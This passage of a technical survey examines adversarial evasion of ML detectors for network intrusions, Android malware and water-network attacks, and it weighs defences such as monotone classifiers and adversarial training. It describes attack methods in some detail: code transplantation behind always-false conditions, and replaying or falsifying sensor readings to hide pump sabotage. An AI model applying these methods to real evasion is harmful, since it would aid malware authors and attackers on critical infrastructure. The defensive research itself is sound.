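The researchers anticipated this objection, so they froze random sets of features and attacked using only the rest. They tried 55,723 different sets on 317 malicious records that the model had classified correctly and with high confidence, for a total of more than 17 million attempts. The success rate began to fall when the number of features the attacker controlled dropped to about 12, and it was just under 50% with five.

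The success rate behind that average may depend on which five features the attacker controls. Suppose that five of the 41 features could each change the answer alone and the other 36 were useless. A random choice of five would include at least one useful feature 49.7% of the time, which is close to the measured rate, but an attacker who controlled only useless features would never succeed. The experiment also limited how many features could change but not how far each could move, so it allowed changes that padding and delays might not achieve.

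### Rules learned from the data

The 2020 study found that constraints did little to stop attacks. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) reported nearly the opposite, that constraints make a model more robust.

The team learned the constraints with Leslie Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks. If the records show SSH only over TCP but DNS over both TCP and UDP, the algorithm keeps the rule "SSH never runs over UDP" and deletes the rule "DNS never runs over UDP". The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers cut NSL-KDD to 11 features, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The algorithm kept 5,330 rules for the traffic data.

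These rules can be too strict, like those CaFA mines. Rules learned from the training records alone wrongly rejected 1.7% of genuine test records.

They also tried to keep modified attacks working by restricting each feature to the range already seen for that type of attack. For example, if recorded traffic floods had rescaled packet rates between 0.75 and 1, a modified flood's rate had to stay in that range.

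Up to 82% of the examples produced by PGD, the standard gradient attack, broke the learned rules. A solver then repaired these examples where it could by changing up to a fifth of the features, and any it could not repair were counted as correctly classified. On a second dataset of phishing websites, enforcing the rules this way restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

However, PGD is poorly suited to such data because it changes many features at once, and the solver repairs the result only after the attack has finished. The same paper introduces an attack that changes one influential feature at a time. After ten steps, at most about 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. Loan records showed a similar difference between PGD and CAPGD, which repairs the record at every step. The 34% therefore probably reflects PGD's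 weakness more than the protection constraints give against a well-designed attack.

### A test with 42 controllable features

Zaro's experiments use newer traffic and a list of features chosen for an attacker, whereas the 2020 study chose features at random. They test two detectors built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would trigger an alarm.

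The attack tries raising and lowering one controllable feature at a time, and keeps a change if the detector's score falls. With the smaller budget it can multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9, and with the larger one by about 5. The table shows recall as a percentage.

| Detector | No attack | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
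| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 18.7 |

Zaro regards the larger budget as a stress test, since few attackers could change so much and still carry out the attack.

Zaro also ran an exact solver on a sample of flows to check whether the search had missed successful attacks on the tree-based detectors. With the larger budget, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of the sampled flows could not evade the random forest through any permitted change, and at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost.

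Zaro suggests that many of the trees' decisions rely on backward and flag features, which the attacker could not modify, but has not checked this. If that explains the result, the result depends heavily on which features are treated as fixed. An attacker who can set flags, or who runs the server at the other end, might do much better against the same detectors.

The attack also produced many flows that could not exist. Zaro checked eight arithmetic relations, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. All genuine test flows satisfied them, but 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke at least one, depending on the attack and budget. As with the loan records, discarding the invalid flows would have made the neural networks look much safer. When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every step, the convolutional network's recall under the larger budget was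 20.7%, close to the 18.7% under the original attack. Even these corrected flows may not correspond to any real sequence of packets. This gap between feature space and problem space matters even more for Android malware.

Fixed features limit how well an attacker can disguise a known kind of attack, but the attacker can also switch to a kind the detector wasn't trained on. Zaro removed each family of attacks from the training data in turn, then tested the detectors on the missing family. Average recall was 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, 25.8% for the convolutional network and 22.8% for the transformer. Against these detectors, an unfamiliar attack would often work better than padding a familiar one.

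### Whether an outsider could do this

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks threaten detectors in use. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that many studies give the attacker information an outsider would not have. A gradient attack needs the model's internal parameters, and a query attack needs its scores or decisions. A company's detector sends its alarms to the company's staff, so an outsider sees none of these.

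The attacker must therefore either change traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results, or develop the attack on a substitute model trained on similar traffic and hope that it transfers. The changed traffic must also still achieve the attacker's goal. Long pauses between packets, for example, would defeat a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a server. elShehaby and Matrawy add that many detectors change over time. In their experiments, continuous retraining made gradient attacks less effective even when the new training data contained no adversarial examples. They accept that these attacks can compromise a detector, but see a large gap between research and practice.

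Zaro's results also suggest that attacks work better when the attacker can query the target model. Under the larger budget, recall fell to 18.7% when the attacker could query the convolutional network, but only to 75.8% when the attacker had to prepare the changes on a substitute network. Under the smaller budget, the attack prepared on the substitute left recall at 99.7%.

The 2020 study by Sheatsley and colleagues is the best evidence here that attackers can succeed despite limits on which features they can change. They counted which features their attack changed most often, and in which direction, and combined the most frequent changes into a fixed set that could be applied to any flow. An attacker could prepare this set in advance, without querying the target. Changing three features was sometimes enough to fool a model on more than 80% of inputs. Sets prepared on one neural network also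 worked on others of the same kind 97% of the time on average. But the sets could include changes, such as a different service, that would break many real attacks.

An attacker needs even less knowledge to make blind changes, such as adding a few random bytes to packets. elShehaby and Matrawy's 2024 paper calls this attack, by Apruzzese and others, one of the most practical in the literature. An attacker might also buy the same detector and practise on it, although a model trained on one company's traffic may behave differently from one trained on another's.

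On this evidence, an outsider who cannot see the detector's answers is unlikely to hide a known attack from a tree-based detector. Neural networks are much more vulnerable if the attacker can see their scores, either through a leak or as an insider.

### Training on features that are hard to change

The Perturb-ability Score, which elShehaby and Matrawy proposed in 2024, is a way to decide which features to leave out of a detector so that an attacker cannot exploit them. It estimates how easily an attacker could change each feature without breaking the connection or the attack, and multiplies five factors:

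$$PS = \sqrt[5]{PS_1 \cdot PS_2 \cdot PS_3 \cdot PS_4 \cdot PS_5}.$$

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| $PS_1$: role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and similar fields, otherwise 1 |
| $PS_2$: number of possible values | 0.5 for two values, rising to 1 for 255 or more |
| $PS_3$: number $n$ of strongly correlated features | $0.5 + 0.5/2^n$ |
| $PS_4$: access | 1 for forward features, and for backward ones closely tied to a forward feature; 0.5 for backward ones tied to several; 0 for the rest |
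| $PS_5$: dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for means and standard deviations, otherwise 1 |

If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero. Scores of 0.87 or more count as high, so a high score can have at most one factor as low as 0.5.

If the length of the longest forward packet correlates strongly with three other features, $PS_3$ is 0.5625, the other factors are 1, and the score is a high 0.89. With the same number of correlations, the mean forward length scores only 0.78 because its $PS_5$ is 0.5. The mean backward length scores 0 if it is not correlated with any forward feature. The fourth factor therefore accounts for replies that depend on the request only when the correlation appears in the data.

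In UNSW-NB15, 25 of 47 features scored zero. elShehaby and Matrawy trained detectors on zero-scoring features alone, and performance barely fell. A neural network's F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, went from 0.9557 to 0.9544. They also replaced the other features with their average values in an already trained detector, which avoids retraining but reduces performance more. On another dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this lowered the random forest's recall from 100% to 95.1%.

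The loss from retraining may be larger elsewhere. The zero-scoring features include destination addresses and ports, from which elShehaby and Matrawy derived the destination's region and the application. In a staged dataset, attacks may go to a few known machines, so a model can learn to recognize those machines instead of the attacks' behavior. Zaro dropped addresses and ports for this reason. Using the region instead of the raw address reduces this risk but may not remove it. A port can also be easy to change when the attacker runs the server, as a botnet operator does.

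Li found that a stricter version of the defence had a much larger drawback. Li fine-tuned three language models to classify flows and tested the defence on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Each model gives a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, and coverage is the share of sets that do. When the models used all features, an attacker who could query their scores lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

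The defence removes every directly controllable feature and every feature calculated from one. To find the calculated features, Li's method changes the controllable ones and records which others change. In the padding example, it would remove the mean of all 18 packets as well as the forward mean, even though the server contributes most of the bytes. None of Li's 180 attempted attacks on the restricted models changed a single byte of the models' input. Removing only the directly controllable features left a gap in coverage of 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

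The stricter defence lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. The models, data and measure differ from those of elShehaby and Matrawy, so the two results are not directly comparable. Li's guarantee covers only the kinds of change the threat model allows. If an attacker can get shorter replies by sending a different request, the backward features that the model still uses will change, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

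## Android malware: features that can be added but not removed

A malicious app that sends text messages to a premium-rate number needs Android's permission to send messages. If its author deletes the request for that permission, the app can't send the messages and the fraud earns no money. Adding an unused permission or code that never runs doesn't stop the fraud from working. An attacker can therefore change most of the features a detector uses, but mainly by adding features rather than removing them.

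Many Android detectors record only whether an item is present. DREBIN, a 2014 detector that researchers still use as a reference point, extracts an app's permissions, system calls, web addresses and components without running the app, and turns them into a vector of zeros and ones. Adding an item changes a 0 to a 1. Changing a 1 to a 0 means taking something out of the program, possibly the part that does the harm. An attacker who can only add has to satisfy

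$$x^*_i \ge x_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

DREBIN gives each feature a weight and sums the weights of the features in an app. Suppose the permission to send messages has a weight of +2, a call that reads the phone's number has a weight of +1.5, and the detector flags any app that scores 2 or more. An app with both features scores 3.5. The attacker adds two features that are common in harmless apps and have a weight of −0.8 each. The score falls to 1.9, so the detector no longer flags the app, although it still contains both suspicious features.

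*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lists other attacks that add harmless content. One of them, against a detector of malicious PDF files, lowered the detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

### From a list of features back to a working app

Software can compute an app's feature vector, but it generally can't turn a changed vector back into an app, because different programs can share a vector and some vectors don't match any working program. The attacker also can't compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the code, as an attacker on an image classifier can with respect to the pixels.

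In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four constraints that an attack on real objects must meet, and built an Android attack to satisfy them.

| Constraint | What the attacker must settle | The Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes software can make automatically | It only adds code |
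| Preserved semantics | Which behaviour must stay the same, and which tests confirm it | The new code sits behind a condition that is never true |
| Plausibility | Whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The new code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the changes must survive | Analysis tools cannot easily tell that the condition is never true |

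Constraints written over feature vectors, like those for loan records, capture only part of this list. An earlier attack by Grosse and others added lines to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components. This preserves the app's behaviour, but a defender can undo the attack by removing permissions that no code uses before running the detector. Another attack, by Yang and others, broke most of the apps it modified.

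Working code also brings other features with it. A call to a system function needs valid parameters and may need a library. Let $z$ be the original app, $x$ its features, $\delta$ the change the attacker wants and $T$ the edits to the app. If $\varphi$ computes the features, the edited app has

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra part, $\eta$, the side-effect features. Suppose each item that lowers the score by 0.8 needs its own supporting call, which raises it by 0.3. Two additions then lower the score only from 3.5 to 2.5, and the attacker needs four to get below 2. Side effects can also help the attacker, since the supporting code may itself look harmless. They vary from app to app, because a call that the app already contains adds nothing.

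Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the vectors exists under the corresponding feature constraints. A defender who shows that no permitted vector evades the detector has ruled out every permitted app too. However, a vector that evades the detector may match no app the attacker can build. Such a vector guarantees a real attack if the attacker knows how to make every permitted change to the vector without side effects, as with the pixels of an image.

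### Transplanting code from harmless apps

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the detector's weights. For each of the 500 features that most strongly indicate a harmless app, the attacker cuts pieces of code out of harmless apps, along with whatever that code needs to work. The attacker inserts each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discards pieces that would raise the malware score overall. Given a malicious app, the attacker ranks the remaining pieces by how far each would lower its score and adds them in that order until the detector classifies the app as harmless. No piece may add more than one new permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

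The condition guarding the new code must always be false, but it must also be hard to prove false, because an analysis tool that could prove it would delete the code as dead. Pierazzi and colleagues build the condition from random logic formulas with about 40 variables and 184 clauses. Such formulas almost never have a solution, and proving that they have none is hard. The condition was false in all 100 million trials.

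The researchers tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Every app that the tool rebuilt without an error evaded the detector. The researchers left out the apps with errors because bugs in research software caused them. Counting those apps as failed attacks gives success rates of 73.3% to 89.5%, depending on the detector and on how far below the detection threshold the attack aimed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The researchers also installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, which would reveal a badly broken app but doesn't run every malicious function.

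Sec-SVM made the attacker add more, but adding was easy. Earlier tests overstated how hard Sec-SVM was to evade because they limited the size of the perturbation. When Herzog and colleagues ran the same attack on newer apps, adding up to 100 pieces to each, it evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time. They used earlier records to calculate the effects on the features instead of rebuilding each app.

Attackers can benefit from adding code without access to a detector's weights. In the same tests, adding randomly chosen pieces of code hid an average of 62.3% of detected malware from the detectors that additions could fool. Herzog and colleagues describe adding 100 pieces as a stress test, and a real attacker might hesitate to add that many.

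### A score that cannot fall

If the attacker can only add, the defender can use a classifier whose score never falls when an item is added. Such a classifier is called monotone. For any set of items $S$ in an app and any additions $A$, its score $f$ satisfies

$$f(S \cup A) \ge f(S).$$

For a weighted sum, this means forbidding negative weights. If the two harmless additions in the example have a weight of zero, they don't change the sum.

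| App | Score with negative weights | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious app with the two suspicious items | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same app with two harmless additions | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Genuine messaging app with the same four items | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The original detector passed the messaging app in the last row because the app's ordinary features offset its suspicious ones. A monotone detector can't offset them, because its weights are non-negative. The messaging app has every feature the first app has, so any non-negative weights that flag the first app also flag the messaging app. The defender has to accept the false alarm or miss the malware.

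A ban on negative weights has to cover every part of the model that an added feature can influence. Herzog and colleagues forbade negative weights only in the last layer of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. The attack still evaded it every time, because the added features lowered the values that reached the last layer. Forbidding negative weights in all layers stopped the attack.

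The features must also not fall when the attacker adds something. Counts meet this requirement, but adding content can lower a proportion. If a feature measures what share of a program's readable text is a certain character, the attacker can lower it by adding other characters, so a monotone classifier that uses this feature offers no guarantee.

### Whether every robust detector is monotone

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that any detector with this kind of robustness is a monotone classifier in another form. They study Windows programs, but the argument is general. Let $M$ be the set of changes an attacker can make, and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if those changes can turn program $P$ into $P'$. A detector with features $\varphi$, score $f$ and threshold $\tau$ is robust if, whenever $P \preceq_M P'$,

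$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

In words, the attacker cannot turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. Features that can only rise, combined with a monotone classifier, are enough to achieve this. The harder claim is the converse. For every robust detector, Gimenez and colleagues state, there are functions $g$ and $h$ such that

$$f \circ \varphi = (f \circ h) \circ (g \circ \varphi),$$

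where $f \circ h$ is monotone. The function $g$ converts the old features into new ones, and $f \circ h$ classifies the program from those.

The proof ranks all feature vectors by their score and defines $g$ to convert each rank into numbers that increase with it. Larger numbers then always mean a higher score, so the classifier that takes them as input is monotone. Because the original detector is robust, the attacker can only raise the new features.

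That last step assumes that the attacker's changes never lower the score, but the definition doesn't require this. If the threshold is 2 and an addition lowers the score from 5 to 3, the detector still labels the app malicious. The definition allows this drop, but the proof doesn't cover it. Applying the argument to the yes-or-no verdict instead of the score fixes the problem, because robustness means that the verdict never changes from yes to no. The result then applies to the detector's verdicts but not its scores.

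The theorem also doesn't provide a useful $g$. The single new feature could be the original detector's score, but a developer who had that score would already have the robust detector. The result shows that a monotone design need not lose accuracy in principle, if an accurate robust detector exists. The guarantee also depends on $M$, so a new attack technique can invalidate it.

Gimenez and colleagues use a system called ERDALT to try to learn $g$ from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces the Windows call CreateFile with its variant CreateFileEx. The CreateFile count falls by 1 and the CreateFileEx count rises by 1, so the CreateFile count isn't safe to use. Their sum doesn't change, so a monotone classifier can use it. ERDALT learns such combinations in a linear layer, which it trains so that no change seen in the examples lowers any of the layer's outputs. It then passes those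 outputs to a monotone network.

ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes have a finite set of effects on the features and the developer knows all of them during training. Side-effect features make this doubtful, because the same piece of code can affect two apps differently.

### What the guarantee costs

Monotone malware detectors have existed since at least 2018, when Incer and others built one for Windows programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower, and Pierazzi and colleagues say it also had many false positives.

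Gimenez and colleagues measured the trade-off with eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs per model. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features chosen to be hard for an attacker to reduce without the source code. They also tested only the EMBER features that never decreased in 1,033 examples of attacks. The table covers only the boosted decision tree models. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

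| Features | Classifier | Area under the curve (%) | Programs that no attack disguised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone | 76.2 | 100 |
| EMBER features that never fell | Ordinary | 93.8 | 100 |
| EMBER features that never fell | Monotone | 86.7 | 100 |

On the full EMBER set, the monotone classifier was less accurate and no more robust, as expected when attackers can lower some of the features. On the hand-picked features, it gained one percentage point of measured robustness and lost 16 points of area under the curve. Most of the protection against these attacks came from choosing the features. The monotone classifier also offers a guarantee against stronger attacks that only raise those features, which a test with eight attacks can't measure. ERDALT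 reached 93.0%, with 96.0% of programs undisguised.

The Android figures from Herzog and colleagues also show a large loss in detection performance. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, trained each detector on those from 2021 and tested it on those from the 30 months between July 2022 and December 2024. Each month the detector learned from the correct labels for 400 new apps, mostly chosen because its predictions for them were the least certain. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

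| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20 |

None of the monotone detectors lost any detections to any of five attacks that add code. This is mathematically guaranteed for a correctly built monotone detector, so the test mainly checks the implementation. The detectors' low F1 scores are a greater concern. The best monotone model scored 38.4%, the same as a detector would score if it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its alarms were correct. Such a detector would miss much of the malware even if it were undisguised.

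### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues propose MalSets, a detector meant to recover some of what monotone detectors lose. It uses multiple-instance learning, which here means treating an app as a bag of separate items and looking for at least one sign of malice among them.

1. A general text model turns the name of each item into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network converts those numbers into 200 values, none of them negative.
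3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value that any item in the app produced.
4. It adds up the 200 maxima with non-negative weights.

Adding an item can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the score never falls. The network in the second step needs no restriction on its weights because it processes each item separately, so a new item can't change its output for the others. DeepDrebin has to restrict every layer to get the same guarantee.

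Taking the maximum also stops weak evidence from adding up. The median app in the dataset has 199 items. If each added 0.01 to a total, a harmless app of that size would score about 2, enough to trigger an alarm in the earlier example, while its maximum would still be 0.01. Replacing the maximum with a sum, while keeping the rest monotone, lowered F1 from 38.4 to 36.3.

MalSets reads names as text, so it can use items that didn't exist during training. Of the distinct items in the test months, 85% never appeared in the training year. The other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 items, which covered a median of 27% of an app's items in the test period.

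A larger vocabulary also eases the problem of the messaging app. If a harmless app contains every item that the detector can see in a malicious one, a monotone detector can't classify both correctly. Herzog and colleagues describe this only briefly, but they appear to find that 32% of malware is in this position with a vocabulary of 10,000 items, 14% with 100,000 and 3% when the detector sees everything.

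The text model may not be essential, however. A version that used the list of 100,000 items but no text model reached an F1 of 40.5, higher than MalSets, although its confidence was a less reliable indicator of its errors. Herzog and colleagues emphasise that, of the monotone detectors in their main test, MalSets loses the smallest share of F1. Its 20% loss is close to the 23% for a weighted sum, and it loses more in absolute terms (9.7 points against 6.9). Its advantage comes largely from starting with a more accurate design. MalSets narrowly beats the ordinary DeepDrebin and gives a guarantee that DeepDrebin lacks, but a defender who expects no attacks would do better with the unrestricted version of MalSets, which has an F1 of 48.1.

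### Training against an attacker that learns

Adversarial training lets a detector keep using evidence that an app is harmless. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns to disguise malware, and they use it both to attack detectors and to train them.

REPLICANT trains on a substitute detector. At each step it either adds a piece of transplanted code or submits the app. The detector's only feedback is whether it classified the app as malicious. Each addition and each failed submission loses a point, and success earns a large reward. REPLICANT therefore learns a general strategy for choosing additions, which it can apply to new apps and other detectors, whereas the earlier attacks start a new search for each app.

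McFadden and colleagues tested REPLICANT on seven types of detector and three feature sets, with at most 20 submissions per app. When the substitute and the target had the same design and features but different training data, REPLICANT succeeded on 96.6% of apps with an average of 3.6 submissions. Across all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, it succeeded on 78.8%. The transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues succeeded on 65.2% with the same pieces of code, and choosing additions at random succeeded on 59.4%, so much of the attacker's success came from having the code to add.

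For adversarial training, the researchers gave the attacker access to the detector's scores. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, then retrained the detector on the disguised apps the attacker produced. Afterwards, neither this attacker nor the transplantation attack succeeded on more than 17% of apps. Detectors trained only on examples from the transplantation attack were over five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT.

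Adversarial training gave less protection when attackers had pieces of code that the defender hadn't used in training. A monotone detector doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee covers any addition from any source. Adversarial training also has to be repeated as apps change. Updating the hardened detectors with newly labelled apps restored the accuracy they had lost, but made them easier to evade. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update preserved both their accuracy and their resistance to evasion.

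None of the seven detectors was monotone, so the study doesn't compare the two defences directly. Herzog and colleagues ran a closer comparison, in which attackers disguised all malware every month and the detectors learned from some of the disguised apps. The transplantation attack's success rate against DRMD, which REPLICANT also attacked, fell from 100% to 26%. DRMD's F1 score was 32.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. A version of MalSets without the guarantee reached 36.7, so the guarantee added only 1.7 points over learning from attacks. That version fell to 30.3 when attackers pushed their apps further below the threshold, which made the detector less likely to select them for labelling.

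### When the attacker can remove features

All these guarantees assume that the attacker leaves the original items in place. People who rent or buy finished malware may have to, since Gimenez and colleagues note that removing a built-in function import requires the source code. A developer who has the source code can rewrite the program. If the example app's developer makes it work without the permission worth +2, its score drops from 3.5 to 1.5, and the monotone detector does not flag it.

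A monotone detector can make removing features safer for the attacker. Every deletion lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so the malware author can try deletions in any order and keep those that don't break the program. If the detector had negative weights, deleting the wrong feature could raise the score.

Substitution has the same effect, since a malware author can replace a suspicious call with an equivalent one that carries less weight. A combined feature like ERDALT's sum of two counts catches this if the training examples included that substitution. Malware authors can also hide calls by obfuscating code, though Pierazzi and colleagues note that antivirus companies often treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

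Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible, but exclude both from their tests. They describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. How much a malware author can remove probably depends on whether Android itself requires the feature. The author can rewrite a call to a library, but Android checks for the permission to send messages however the program is written. Permissions like this should be the hardest features to remove, as long as the fraud depends on sending messages.

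## A water distribution network: sensors behind controllers the attacker has not taken

Unlike the author of a malicious app, who controls the whole app, someone who attacks a water network usually controls only part of it, because its tanks and pumping stations can be kilometres apart and run on separate computers. Sensors in the rest of the network still report accurate readings, and any false readings have to be consistent with them.

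### How readings reach the detector

Sensors in a water network measure levels, pressures and flows, and actuators such as pumps and valves change them. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers, read the sensors and command the actuators. Each PLC runs one part of the process, such as a pumping station, and reports to a central supervisory system. Staff watch the network from there, and a detector can check the incoming readings for signs of an attack.

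*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who has already disturbed the process, for example by stopping a pump, and wants to hide this from the detector. The attacker changes the readings on their way from the PLCs to the supervisory system. Stuxnet, the malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges, also used false readings to hide what it was doing.

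An attacker in this position can deceive the detector without affecting the PLC, which still receives true readings. Falsifying a reading before it reaches the PLC is harder, because the PLC acts on the false value and the rest of the plant responds. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which the same false data had to both fool the detector and carry out the physical attack. That study found no effective attack, even for an attacker who knew the detector's internals and the plant's future states.

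### Why a false reading can raise an alarm

Suppose water flows into a tank at 2.5 cubic metres an hour and a pump removes 1.8, so the volume rises by 0.7. The reported rise in volume, $dV/dt$, should equal the reported inflow minus the reported outflow. The size of any mismatch is

$$r = \left| \frac{dV}{dt} - q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}} \right|.$$

An attacker stops the pump and hides the rising water by replaying the previous day's level readings. The flow meters report through a PLC that the attacker doesn't control.

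| Situation (cubic metres an hour) | Reported rise | Inflow | Outflow | Mismatch $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pump stopped, true readings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump stopped, old level readings | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Pump stopped, old level and outflow readings | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

True readings always balance, even during an attack. The old level readings look ordinary on their own, but they create a mismatch. The attacker can remove it by also falsifying the outflow reading, which requires control of the second PLC.

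These flow rates come from a real test plant, where *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar balance with a tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres an hour. Engineers can write such a rule for one tank, but a large plant has many such relations, and a detector can learn them from past readings instead.

### A detector that learns normal readings

Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in a set of readings and tries to reproduce them. It trains only on normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings well and unusual combinations badly. For $n$ sensors with readings $r_i$ and reproduced values $v_i$, the reconstruction error is

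$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - v_i)^2.$$

The designers set the alarm threshold at the 99.5th percentile of this error on the normal readings used for training. To reduce false alarms further, the detector averages the error over a short window and raises an alarm only if the average exceeds the threshold.

The tests used BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated distribution network, and WADI, a dataset from a physical test plant in Singapore with reservoirs, consumer tanks, pumps and three PLCs. Some pump and valve states are listed as sensors in both datasets.

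| | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | 43 | 82 |
| Time between readings | 15 minutes | 1 second |
| Normal operation recorded | 365 days | 14 days |
| Physical attacks | 14 | 15 |
| Averaging window | 45 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Recall without concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The original BATADAL attacks already included some falsified readings, so the researchers simulated them again without any.

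Recall here is the share of moments during an attack at which the detector raises an alarm, not the share of attacks that staff would notice. If recall falls to 0.12 during a ten-minute attack on WADI, the detector still raises an alarm for about 72 seconds. Whether staff act on those alarms depends partly on the false alarms, which at a rate of 0.01 add up to about 14 minutes a day.

### Three attackers and three methods

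Erba and colleagues distinguish attackers by which readings they can see and which they can change.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | How this might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All sensors | All sensors | A break-in at the supervisory system |
| Partially constrained | All sensors | Some sensors | A wiretap on the network and one compromised substation |
| Fully constrained | Some sensors | The same sensors | One compromised substation |

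These attackers had three ways to hide a physical attack. The first is to replay readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. It requires no knowledge of the detector and no computation.

The iterative attack assumes full knowledge of the detector. The attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. The attacker repeats this with other sensors until the error falls below the threshold or the attempts run out.

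The third method is for an attacker who knows only that the detector uses deep learning. Testing readings on the real detector could set off the alarm, so the attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it. During the physical attack, the autoencoder changes the abnormal readings to fit the patterns it has learned. A final step rounds pump states to "on" or "off" and, for example, sets a pump's speed to zero if the pump is off.

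The table gives the detector's recall under each method. In the rows with a limited number of sensors, the attacker can read all of them.

| Dataset | Sensors changed | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 35 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| | Those of one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
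| WADI | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| | Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

### Partial replay

Replaying every sensor hid the attacks almost completely, because the old readings were consistent with one another. Replaying only 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94 because, as in the tank example, the mixture of old and current readings was easier to detect than the attack itself.

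Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises recall unless the attacker can change at least 95% of the sensors. That is roughly right for BATADAL, where replay began to help the attacker at 40 of 43 sensors, but not for WADI, where replaying 70 of the 82 sensors (85%) lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.55. Replaying ten or fewer WADI sensors also lowered recall, which rose only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60. Replaying a few sensors may lower recall because it removes abnormal readings but doesn't disturb the learned relations enough to offset their loss.

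### Why four sensors can be enough

The iterative attack lowered recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing only four of 82 sensors. The detector's use of an average helps to explain this. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, four sensors close to the disturbance each have a difference of 0.5 between the actual and reproduced value, and the other 78 each have a difference of 0.05. The error is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.5^2 + 78 \times 0.05^2}{82} = 0.0146,$$

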